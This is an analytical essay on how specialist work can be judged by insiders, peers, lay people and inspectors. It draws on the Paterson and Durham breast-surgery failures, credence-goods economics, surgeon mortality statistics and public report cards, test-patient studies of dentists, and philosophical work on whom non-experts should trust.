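# Who should judge specialist work: internal, peer and outside evaluation, and the conditions under which each works

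## What it takes to judge specialist work

Hospitals, universities, courts and governments regularly have to decide whether a specialist has done a job well. Specialist work, such as surgery, structural engineering, laboratory science and the building of advanced AI systems, takes long training to do and usually to judge. Most people who depend on this work lack that training, and those who have it are often the specialist's colleagues, rivals or friends. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have written about the consequences, and public inquiries have documented at length cases in which evaluation failed.

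One such case was still unfolding in north-east England in the autumn of 2026. Rachel Gray, from Sunderland, had a breast removed at 37 after the hospital told her this was her only surgical option. As LBC reported in *NHS trust to review 4,500 more breast cancer cases after failings*, she later joined a support group and contacted the County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust, the public body that runs the service. She learned only then that she should have been offered a smaller operation, which removes the cancer and reshapes the breast. She could not have worked this out herself.

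The trust now has specialists from other hospitals rereading old records. When HuffPost Greece published its report, *Βρετανία*, they had reviewed 538 cases and found that 321 patients had been harmed in some way. Up to 4,500 more cases are waiting. Nine specialists review about 80 cases a month, or roughly nine each, and the trust estimates in its board papers that the remaining work will take five years.

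### Credence goods

Gray received what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) added this category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Phillip Nelson had sorted goods in 1970 by when the buyer finds out how good they are. In the summary that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, people know what petrol is before they buy it, have to inspect clothes (a search good) before buying, and discover the quality of wine (an experience good) by drinking it.

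A good outcome may not show whether the work was needed, as the examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) illustrate. If a mechanic changes brake shoes too early, the car brakes just as well as it would if the old shoes had been faulty. A patient who loses a healthy appendix gets on just as well as one whose appendix was diseased. Bad outcomes are not much more informative. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up can start to hurt, so toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something.

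Wine buyers mostly judge the wine themselves, and they stop buying from a merchant who sells them bad wine. This check is largely missing for credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after purchase. Worse, the person who decides what the customer needs is often the person who supplies it, and that person can do too little or too much. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after the repair is done and paid for, because the expert may have charged for work never done or done work that nobody needed.

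All of this appears in the record of Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who operated near Birmingham at the public hospital trust Heart of England and at two private hospitals later owned by Spire. A court sent him to prison in 2017 for wounding patients. The *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) drew on evidence from 211 patients or their relatives. About a third described incomplete breast surgery, and another third described unnecessary treatment. The inquiry also reported that he frequently gave procedures a cancer code when there was no cancer, which he denied.

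Two of these patients credited his surgery with saving their lives. Doctors who reviewed the first woman's treatment told her that her mastectomy had been complete and correct. The second woman learned that he had left breast tissue behind, and she needed another operation to remove it, but she still called him a "brilliant surgeon". Asking the two women would not have shown which operation had been done properly.

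A breast surgeon with the patient's notes, however, could tell whether the treatment was appropriate. One who read about 150 sets of notes for compensation claims estimated that around 1% showed appropriate care. People who sue are not a representative sample, and about a tenth of the patients who gave evidence said that reviewers had found their treatment appropriate. A mastectomy is therefore a credence good for the patient, who can't judge its quality even afterwards, but much closer to an experience good for another surgeon who can examine her. The obvious remedy is to have someone better placed judge the work, and people usually think first of an insider.

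### Three meanings of "insider"

"Insider" can mean someone who knows the specialism, someone who has access to the work and its records, or someone who has ties to the people whose work is being judged, such as friendship, a common employer, shared income or an old quarrel. These often go together, but not always.

Philosophers have mostly written about the knowledge needed to judge specialist work. In *Experts*, Grundmann defends a definition of an expert as someone who has more evidence about a field than most people, reasons from it more reliably, and is also competent enough in absolute terms. Expertise in a field doesn't include knowledge of every case, so a surgeon can be an expert on mastectomies without knowing what happened in a particular operating theatre in Solihull.

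The colleagues who discussed Paterson's cases all had relevant training, but only some of them had seen the evidence. His public patients' cases went to a multidisciplinary team, in which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet to agree on each patient's treatment. The oncologists said that he had left too much tissue and should operate again. He replied that he had removed everything. One colleague at those meetings told the inquiry that the oncologists had examined the patients and seen the bulge of tissue, but that this colleague had not.

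Evaluators can also rely on someone else's knowledge. Grundmann imagines a man called Max who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician as a friend, who answers whenever Max asks. Max will nearly always be right, but he is still not a mathematician. Many official evaluators are in Max's position. A generalist with a specialist adviser can reach sound verdicts as long as the adviser is competent and honest, but has little means of noticing when the adviser no longer is.

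Evaluators can have access without having ties to those they judge. The specialists rereading the Durham records do, and embedded assessments are an attempt to arrange this deliberately by giving outside evaluators something like an employee's access to an AI company.

Four kinds of evaluator judge most specialist work. An internal evaluator is employed by the organisation whose work is being judged. An external peer shares the specialism but works for another organisation. A lay evaluator, such as a client or a generalist official, lacks the specialism. A state inspector acts for a public authority and usually has legal powers to enter premises and demand documents. Their typical positions are as follows, with many exceptions.

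| Evaluator | Knowledge of the specialism | Access to the work and its records | Ties to the people under judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluator | High in a colleague, lower in a manager | Daily and detailed | Strong |
| External peer | High | Whatever the organisation opens up | Anything from none to close friendship or rivalry |
| Lay evaluator | Low | Own case, plus published material | Usually weak |
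| State inspector | Broad, seldom deep | Wide in law, thin in practice | Few at first, more with repeated contact |

In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide from the Australian parliament's library, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) argue that lay evaluators who know too little to judge what to believe can still use everyday social judgement to decide whom to believe. For instance, they can ask about an expert's interests and track record. Thomas and Buckmaster concede that every such method has problems.

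State inspectors have a different weakness, because they may rate a whole institution rather than each specialist in it. Heart of England held the highest rating from the national health inspectorates for 2003 to 2005, and an oncologist first raised concerns about Paterson inside the trust in 2003. The rating covered the whole hospital trust, so it would be unfair to read it as approval of one surgeon, but a patient choosing where to have an operation might well have read it that way.

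### Four requirements

An evaluator of specialist work needs the knowledge to recognise quality, access to the evidence, and a reason to report truthfully. The evaluator or someone else also needs the power to act on the report.

Access must include aggregate figures as well as individual cases, because some faults show only across many cases. Swissinfo reports in *Decenas de mujeres sufrieron atención deficiente de cáncer de mama* that almost half the women diagnosed with breast cancer at the Durham trust had a mastectomy, against a British average of 27%. Gray could not have seen that from her own treatment, but anyone with the trust's and the national figures could have. A high rate cannot show which operations were unnecessary, however, and a unit with unusually advanced cancers might have a good explanation for it.

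The third requirement, a reason to report truthfully, failed repeatedly around Paterson, mostly because people kept quiet rather than because they lied. Some of the pathologists who signed a letter of concern to Heart of England's chief executive in 2007 also handled samples from Paterson's private patients, through a partnership. He stopped sending them work, and the partnership lost the income. Around a dozen health professionals told the Paterson Inquiry that they had known of other people's complaints at the time, and some of them seem to have taken this as a reason to do nothing themselves. Several consultants who worked at both the trust and the private hospital did not warn the private hospital's director, one of them assuming that the trust had already done so. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, later investigated four doctors who had complained, because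 they had worked alongside Paterson. The inquiry did not regard this as a direct result of their complaints, but some doctors concluded that speaking up would draw attention to them.

Some people did report, but then the fourth requirement was missing. In 2007 the trust asked Colm Hennessy, a breast surgeon from elsewhere, to review Paterson's clinical performance, and it afterwards told Paterson to stop performing incomplete mastectomies. In 2008 it invited another outside surgeon, Martin Lee, to check for them by watching Paterson carry out five operations. Lee saw none, but he reported poor attention to sterility and some uncertainty about whether the procedures were complete. Five operations is a tiny sample from a surgeon who performed 1,207 mastectomies at the trust between 1998 and 2011, and a surgeon who is being watched has good reason to follow correct procedure. Around 2010 Lee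 asked what the trust had done about the faults he did find, and it seemed to him that it had not done much.

Mark Newbold then took over as chief executive in August 2010. One of the oncologists who had raised concerns years earlier approached him in a hospital car park and offered to send him an audit. Newbold also met women who had heard of doubts about their surgeon and had never had a follow-up. He suspended Paterson in 2011 and recalled Paterson's patients. By then, much of the complaint's substance was eight years old. A truthful report may eventually have an effect even if the people who made it have no power to enforce it, but in this case a great many patients had operations in the meantime.

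Some evaluators lack power by design. Coroners in England, the judges who investigate certain deaths, issued 647 reports in 2025 on how to prevent future deaths. The law firm Weightmans notes in *Coroners Are Judges, Not Regulators* (2026) that they cannot enforce the changes they call for or monitor whether anyone makes them.

### Noise and bias

An evaluator who meets all four requirements will still make mistakes, and the type of mistake matters. Two of the surgeons rereading the Durham records might disagree about a borderline mastectomy because one of them is tired or has just read a much worse case. Error that varies at random between evaluators or occasions is called noise. Averaging several judgements reduces it, because readings that are too harsh and too lenient partly cancel out.

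Bias is error in a consistent direction. If all nine surgeons had trained in units that routinely removed the whole breast, all nine would be inclined to excuse it. Adding a tenth with the same training would make the panel more confident but no more accurate. One of Paterson's private patients had a similar worry about her own review. She did not regard the consultant who reassessed her care as independent, because he had already treated her.

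Second opinions and larger panels reduce noise in evaluations, but reducing bias takes evaluators who do not share it. Agreement within a panel is therefore good evidence of low noise but no evidence about a bias that its members have in common. Ignorance probably leads mainly to noise and personal ties mainly to bias, though ignorance can also cause bias. For example, patients who rate a surgeon by his bedside manner will all err in the same direction if he is charming.

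### Three purposes

How much each kind of error matters depends on the evaluation's purpose. One purpose is to rank candidates for a post, a grant or a prize. An evaluator who is equally generous to everybody does no harm here, because the order stays the same. Favouring some candidates does harm, and noise will decide the close calls. Ranking also doesn't establish whether the top candidate is any good.

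When evaluators pass or fail people against a standard, the main danger is uniform generosity, because it lets everyone pass. A private hospital in Britain makes this kind of judgement when it decides whether to grant a consultant "practising privileges", the permission to treat patients there. Some witnesses told the Paterson Inquiry that hospitals still granted these as a matter of course. The evaluator needs to be independent enough to refuse, and a refusal has to have consequences.

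Evaluators who look for faults to repair need detail, and the people who can supply it are usually those who made the faults or work next to them. They tend to talk more freely to a visitor who has come to help than to one who can end their careers. That is an argument for using internal evaluators and friendly peers to find faults, even if one might hesitate to let them decide who gets a licence.

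Problems arise when an organisation uses a process designed for one purpose to serve another. Heart of England investigated Paterson through its personnel procedures, which guaranteed him confidentiality, so his patients did not know of the concerns while he went on operating. The inquiry thought this was a mistake. The Durham trust had the opposite difficulty, with many visitors looking for improvements to make. County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust (2025) traced the concerns about its breast service to a 2019 visit by Getting It Right First Time, a national improvement programme, and a 2024 peer review by the regional cancer alliance. Surgeons visited again in January 2025 for the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Report on the Breast Surgery Service* (2025). The trust began its own review that February, after a patient safety incident. A later governance report, which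 The Straits Times covered in *Breast cancer patients in Britain harmed by state-run surgery unit*, described a decade of systemic failures. Visiting peers rely on the hospital to act on what they find. An inspector with the power to close the unit could have forced action sooner, but staff might have told the inspector much less.

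## Judging specialists by their results

Someone who knows nothing about surgery can compare two surgeons by how many of their patients die. A lay evaluator who judges by results doesn't need to understand the specialist's methods or trust the specialist's colleagues.

Judging specialists by their results works only if someone can observe the outcome. Paterson's patients, for example, couldn't see whether he had left breast tissue behind. The outcome must also come soon enough for someone to act on it, occur often enough to distinguish skill from luck, and depend mainly on the specialist. Death within 30 days of heart surgery is easy to observe and comes quickly, which helps to explain why so much of the research concerns heart surgeons.

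Even deaths can be hard to attribute to a specialist's work. Several American states publish death rates after percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist opens a blocked heart artery from the inside. But *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* cites recent case reviews in which few of the deaths came directly from a complication of the procedure, and most happened because the patients were already very ill.

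### How many operations it takes

Suppose that one surgeon's patients die at a true rate of 2% and another's at 4%. An evaluator wants a test that wrongly declares two equal surgeons different only 5% of the time (the significance level) and detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time (the power). The standard formula for the number of operations needed from each surgeon is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

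The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The square bracket measures how much luck affects the two records, and the last term is the square of the gap between the death rates. With 0.02 and 0.04 this becomes:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,137

Slightly different versions of the formula give a few more, so the comparison needs about 1,140 operations by each surgeon. By then, about 23 of the better surgeon's patients and 46 of the worse one's will have died. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (2013), in *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, put a heart surgeon's typical caseload at around 100 operations a year and a bowel cancer surgeon's at around 10. At those rates, the comparison would take more than eleven years for heart surgeons and over a century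 for bowel cancer surgeons.

A failure that is a hundred times rarer takes roughly a hundred times as many cases to measure. If the two death rates were 0.02% and 0.04%, one surgeon would still be twice as dangerous as the other, but the evaluator would need nearly 118,000 operations from each to detect the difference.

Comparing one surgeon with a national average is easier, because the average is known fairly precisely. With the same approach, detecting a rate of 4% against an average of 2% takes about 480 operations, which is still more than most surgeons do. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, collected the national death rates and typical caseloads in the table below from published British data covering 2010 to 2014. The last two columns show the expected number of deaths for each caseload, first at the national death rate and then at three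 times that rate.

| Operation | National death rate | Typical operations per surgeon | Expected deaths at the national rate | Expected deaths at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach or gullet cancer | 4.5% | 23 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Planned aortic aneurysm repair | 2.2% | 32 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
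| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% | 75 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

A colon surgeon with 55 operations and triple the normal death rate had only about a 20% chance of standing out statistically. Harrison and colleagues thought it unlikely that any thyroid surgeon would do enough operations in a career to give a good chance of detecting even five times the normal death rate. About three in four surgeons with that rate would record no deaths in 69 operations. The published figures classed all but one of the surgeons as acceptable, which is what one would expect from a test this weak, whether or not the surgeons were good.

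Even the combined results of a whole hospital often don't supply enough cases. In *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, the benchmark death rate for removing the head of the pancreas is 2.7%. A hospital doing 20 of these operations a year would stand out only if its death rate over two years reached about 14%. Small hospitals also tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of league tables, as *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* explains. If every hospital had a true death rate of 10%, one doing 100 operations a year would usually record between 4% and 16%, and one doing 500 would usually record between about 7% and 13%.

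Combining results also hides individuals, as happened with Paterson and Heart of England's top rating.

### Heart surgeons' report cards

Even when surgeons have done enough operations to be judged by their results, publishing those results gives them a reason to improve the numbers, and the easiest way may be to choose healthier patients. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary artery bypass surgery. In 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing both. In a survey of cardiac surgeons a few years later, 63% said these "report cards" had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

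Those are only opinions, but Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found the same pattern in the records of Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania, the two report-card states, with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. They used hospital spending in the year before admission to measure how ill patients had been. Among bypass patients, this spending fell by about 4% to 5% in the report-card states relative to the others.

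Their main innovation was to follow everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as everyone who had surgery. A surgeon can decline to do a bypass, but a heart attack is an emergency and the patient nearly always goes to the nearest hospital. Heart attack patients in the two states didn't become healthier, so the change among bypass patients probably came from selection.

The policy appeared to work when judged only by the surgeons' own patients, but some outcomes worsened among sicker heart attack patients. Among patients who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, similar to the improvement that earlier studies had credited to the report cards. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, and were therefore sicker, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also rose.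 Deaths in this group increased in one version of the analysis but not clearly in another.

Dranove and colleagues did find that more of the sickest heart attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which may well have been better at treating them. But costs went up, healthier patients gained little from their extra operations, and the net effect was harmful. The evidence comes from two states and covers at most the first four years, when mostly the same surgeons were still working. Over a few more years, hospitals might have improved and weak surgeons might have left.

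Defenders of report cards reply that statisticians can adjust for risk. Statisticians estimate each patient's chance of dying from age, other illnesses and similar facts, and add these chances up to get the expected deaths among a surgeon's patients. They then divide the actual deaths by the expected deaths and multiply by the state's average death rate. If a surgeon loses 4 patients out of 100 when 5 deaths were expected, and the state average is 2%, the adjusted rate is 4 ÷ 5 × 2%, or 1.6%. The surgeon's raw rate of 4% is worse than average but the adjusted rate is better, so the surgeon should have no reason to turn sick patients away.

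Raw death rates would be far worse, but surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania still seem to have avoided sick patients even though both states adjusted for risk. One reason is that surgeons can see differences between patients that the database doesn't record. Two patients may both have "diabetes" on their records when one is plainly much sicker. Even if the risk model is right on average, a surgeon can have bad luck, and a few unexpected deaths can ruin a reputation, while a few unexpected survivals do much less to build one. Weak surgeons have a further incentive to avoid sick patients, because they may do nearly as well as good surgeons on healthy ones, which makes their lack of skill harder to detect.

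Risk adjustment also gives surgeons something new to manipulate. Williams, Modgil and colleagues mention the concern that surgeons upgrade their patients' recorded risk factors, which raises the number of expected deaths even though the patients are no sicker. Some authorities have tried leaving the most desperate cases out of the figures. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk-averse behaviour declined after some of them excluded heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Given the incentives, that seems sensible to me, but nobody can then use the figures to judge how surgeons treat those patients.

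### Later evidence on publication

Later studies are more favourable to publication. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006) examined the scheme fifteen years after it began. Patients who picked a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Heart surgeons do many operations, so their rankings can be informative despite the noise. But good results did not bring a larger share of the market, which shows that patients made little use of the rankings. Surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Some were probably just unlucky, but if most were poor surgeons, future patients benefited.

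England began publishing bowel cancer surgeons' death rates in June 2013. In *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) followed 111,431 people with bowel cancer, whether or not they had surgery, which avoided the main weakness of the early New York studies. The share who had a major operation was 63.3% before publication and 63.2% after. Among those having planned operations, the predicted risk of death within 90 days stayed at 2.7%, but the actual death rate fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend.

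Vallance and colleagues also looked for gaming. They found no sign that surgeons were labelling planned operations "urgent", which would take them out of the published figures, or exaggerating patients' general ill health on the one subjective measure in the risk model. Death rates after emergency operations, which did not count towards the published figures, stayed at around 15%. This makes a general improvement in bowel surgery a less likely explanation, though emergency patients differ in many ways and the study had no comparison country where results were not published.

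Surgeons may prepare patients more carefully when they know their results are being counted, which could explain the English result, although the same figures could rarely identify a bad bowel surgeon. Publication can therefore improve care even when the figures are too noisy to rank surgeons or help patients choose one.

Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, reviewed 45 studies from several countries and found "moderate" evidence that public reporting improves clinical outcomes. They define "moderate" as more than half of the relevant studies finding a significant benefit, so readers can infer little from the rating about the size of the benefit. I think public reporting probably helps somewhat overall, and that the harm to very sick patients in New York and Pennsylvania was real but not inevitable.

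### What patients' ratings measure

Patients can also report on results. *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction* cites a survey of 1,000 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, in which 75% said they would choose a doctor based on ratings alone and 88% said they would avoid one on the same basis.

In *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (2016), Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues compared online ratings with risk-adjusted death rates for the 614 heart surgeons listed in five American states' public reports. They found ratings for 590 of them, averaging 4.4 out of 5. The correlation between ratings and death rates was −0.06, which was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that higher ratings perfectly tracked lower death rates. The quarter of surgeons with the lowest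 death rates and the quarter with the highest both averaged 4.4 stars.

The correlation of −0.06 between patients' ratings and death rates is weaker evidence against ratings than it looks, because the death rates are noisy. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes a study of 2,724 physicians in Illinois in which outcome measures had a median reliability of only 0.1. Reliability is the share of the variation between surgeons' records that reflects real differences rather than chance. If death rates in the five states were equally unreliable, even a perfect measure of skill would have a correlation with them of only about −0.3. The ratings are noisy too, because the median number of reviews per surgeon was four. Patients may know a little more than the correlation suggests, but there is no good reason to think they know much about who is likely to survive.

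Comparing patients' ratings with the opinions of other doctors avoids the noise in death rates. For *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018) collected 223,715 reviews of 41,104 American physicians, of whom 1,142 appeared on a list of "top doctors" chosen through peer review. Overall, patients rated the listed doctors no differently from the others, but ratings did differ in four specialties, including family medicine and paediatrics. Peers can be wrong too, so this shows only that patients and doctors mostly reward different things. Patients can reasonably rate how long they waited and whether the doctor listened, because they can judge both for themselves.

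### Test clients

Nobody knows what treatment ordinary patients should have received. A researcher can avoid this problem by sending a client whose needs are already known. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists in Zurich and recorded what each recommended. The patient appeared richer on some visits and poorer on others, and sometimes hinted at getting a second opinion.

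Swiss dentists' recommendations for a test patient who needed no treatment varied widely, and 28% of them were for unnecessary treatment. The Journalist's Resource, in *28% of Swiss dentists recommend unnecessary fillings*, describes this as dentists abusing their advantage over patients. That may be true of many of them, but the figure alone doesn't prove it. When a patient needs no treatment, any wrong recommendation is for too much, so an honest dentist who misreads an X-ray looks the same as a greedy one. Detecting dentists who treat too little would require a second test patient who does need treatment.

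In the 2017 working paper, Gottschalk and colleagues measured dentists' spare capacity by the wait for the next available appointment. Dentists with shorter waits recommended significantly more unnecessary treatment. This points to a financial motive, because honest mistakes should not depend much on how busy a dentist is, although busy dentists might also simply be better. On standard visits, dentists made fewer unnecessary recommendations when the patient appeared better off. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference.

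Test clients solve the credence-good problem directly, since the evaluator knows the right answer before the specialist gives one. But someone with specialist knowledge has to establish that answer first. The experiment also measured dentists in general rather than any particular dentist, because a single bad recommendation could be a slip. And test clients mostly show what specialists recommend rather than how well they carry it out, since healthy volunteers won't undergo surgery such as a mastectomy just to test a surgeon's technique.

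### Failures that come too rarely or too late

For some work, none of these methods can judge results in time, because failures are rare and a clean record is therefore weak evidence. After n cases without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A thousand faultless operations are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes in a row, assuming that neither the specialist nor the work changes during that time.

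Results can also come too late. Paterson performed roughly 90 mastectomies a year at Heart of England. If the cancers that returned because of tissue he left behind had taken five years to appear, he would have done more than 400 further operations before the first results came in. A table of deaths within 30 days would have shown nothing unusual, because he mostly harmed patients in other ways.

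Evaluators can't wait for catastrophic failures in fields such as nuclear power or aviation, where even one is too many. Test clients don't help much, since nobody can safely stage a real disaster. Evaluators have to measure something that happens earlier and more often. For surgery, Harrison and colleagues suggest complications, readmissions and whether staff take routine precautions against infection and blood clots, and other researchers have tried rating videos of operations. Lay evaluators still need a specialist to choose such measures, because the choice depends on knowing which small faults lead to serious harm.

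## What people outside a specialism can judge in the work itself

When results come too rarely or too late, evaluators have to judge the work as it happens, or the specialist's own account of it. This is hardest for lay evaluators when two specialists disagree. A juror may have to decide between one engineer who testifies that a bridge was sound and another who testifies that it was not.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that a lay evaluator might use to choose between specialists: their arguments, the agreement of other specialists, other specialists' appraisals of them (including formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thought that each kind could sometimes justify trusting one specialist over another, but that none always would.

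### Arguments the listener cannot check

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a listener outside the specialism can check it, and esoteric if they can't. A juror can find out whether an engineer visited a bridge, but not whether a hairline crack in a particular kind of weld matters. Most premises in a specialist's argument are esoteric, and outsiders also can't judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion.

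A juror who can't tell whether two opposing engineers' answers are right can still watch how they argue. If one engineer answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them.

Grundmann doubts that any of this has much value, since a quack may perform as well as a competent expert or better. A listener could solve the problem by counting only the good objections and the correct answers, but would need the specialism to identify them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. That seems too strong for two surgeons with no practice in rhetoric who disagree in a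 clinic. It fits public controversies such as climate change much better, because some of the people involved argue for a living.

### Experts who copied each other

Goldman argues that asking more specialists does not necessarily help, because their agreement may be worth no more than one opinion. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them agreeing with him adds no support to his view.

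He makes the point with probabilities. Suppose that a specialist, X, believes some claim. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio:

P(X believes it, if it is true) ÷ P(X believes it, if it is false)

If a second specialist, Y, believes the claim too, the evaluator multiplies that ratio by another:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

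Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X is then four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true, so an evaluator who began at even odds should be 80% confident once X accepts it. If Y is equally good, worked separately and also accepts the claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and confidence to 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds nothing and confidence stays at 80%. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, but just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, because Y's agreement is then no more likely for a true claim than for a false one.

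A person who relies on someone else's judgment can still add evidence by checking the reasoning behind it. If the second person agrees 90% of the time when the first is right but only 60% of the time when the first is wrong, agreement is 1.5 times as likely when the first is right. Their agreement would then raise confidence that the first is right from about 80% to about 86%.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that agreement without independence is not always worthless, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation above treats X's reliability as known, but in practice the evaluator is unsure of it, so a follower's agreement might count for something. If the follower chose X carefully from several candidates, that choice is some evidence that X was worth choosing.

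Levy has a more practical worry, that lay people can't tell healthy deference among scientists from groupthink. Scientists have to depend on one another, because a co-author often can't repeat a colleague's part of the work and a biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust. To judge climate sceptics' accusation of groupthink among climate scientists, a lay evaluator would need to know how much deference is normal and healthy in that field, and only someone who knows the field can say.

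Grundmann is more hopeful. He thinks lay people may treat working scientists as minimally competent, because science selects them through training and open competition, and may then follow a large consensus among them. They should stop following it if they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did when Soviet biology suppressed dissent under Lysenko. This is sensible advice about climate change, but it gives little help with questions on which no wider community has a view, such as whether a particular surgeon operates well.

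### Reputation, interests and track record

Goldman treats qualifications as a form of agreement among specialists, because established specialists award them to people who have mastered what the establishment considers fundamental. A whole field can therefore certify its members in something that doesn't work. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the mental health professions had doubtful expertise despite their many credentials. Qualifications also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

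Informal standing may be no better. Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, had experts at a series of workshops rate themselves and each other. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85 overall, and at between 0.67 and 0.94 in the five groups. The experts agreed closely about who was best, but standing was a poor guide to who answered questions accurately. An outsider who asked around would have heard much the same recommendation from everybody, and might easily have mistaken that agreement for good evidence.

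Lay evaluators can often find out who pays a specialist. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with non-profit sponsors had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the company-funded analyses were wrong, since companies may prefer to study their most promising drugs, but a reader would be foolish to ignore it. Knowing about interests helps less when both sides have them, or when a whole field exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. It also doesn't help a reader identify the many people who are honest and disinterested but incompetent.

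Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Once lay people have verified a few specialists in this way, those specialists can train or vouch for others. But track records can be hard to get. A juror can't look up a witness's past predictions, and Grundmann points out that historians and philosophers seldom make any. Most surgeons' records, as the death rates showed, mostly reflect luck.

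Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence, often well. But he objects that the evidence only helps them extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong scientists will use it to find more of the wrong scientists. Goldman's best answer is the eclipse, because people can see it without already trusting astronomers. Where outsiders can never see anything comparable, Levy is probably right.

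### Surgeons who watch other surgeons

Outsiders can see quality in a piece of work only if it is visible to someone. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8, a wide spread for practising specialists.

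Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. After adjustment for risk, 14.5% of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively. The lowest-rated surgeons also took longer to operate (137 minutes, compared with 98), and more of their patients needed a second operation.

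By the formula used earlier for death rates, telling apart two surgeons with those complication rates would take about 157 operations each, or about 5,500 each if deaths were used instead. Colleagues detected the difference between the groups from a single recording of each surgeon. But each quarter had only five surgeons, so the result doesn't show that one video is enough to judge an individual.

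A letter to the same journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that gastric bypass follows a fairly standard technique and that the finding might not apply to other operations. Later studies of other operations partly answer this. The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* lists a study of 171 bowel operations in which 8.7% of patients had complications when their surgeon's videos had reached a pass mark, compared with 25% when the videos had not. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* similarly reports that, for partial kidney removal in Michigan, patients of higher-rated surgeons had shorter stays, fewer readmissions and less frequent tumour at the edge of the cut.

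Still, a rating for one operation may not apply to another. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, compared 20 surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. The top quarter finished about 12 minutes sooner, so their dexterity did carry over, but it made no measurable difference to patients' outcomes.

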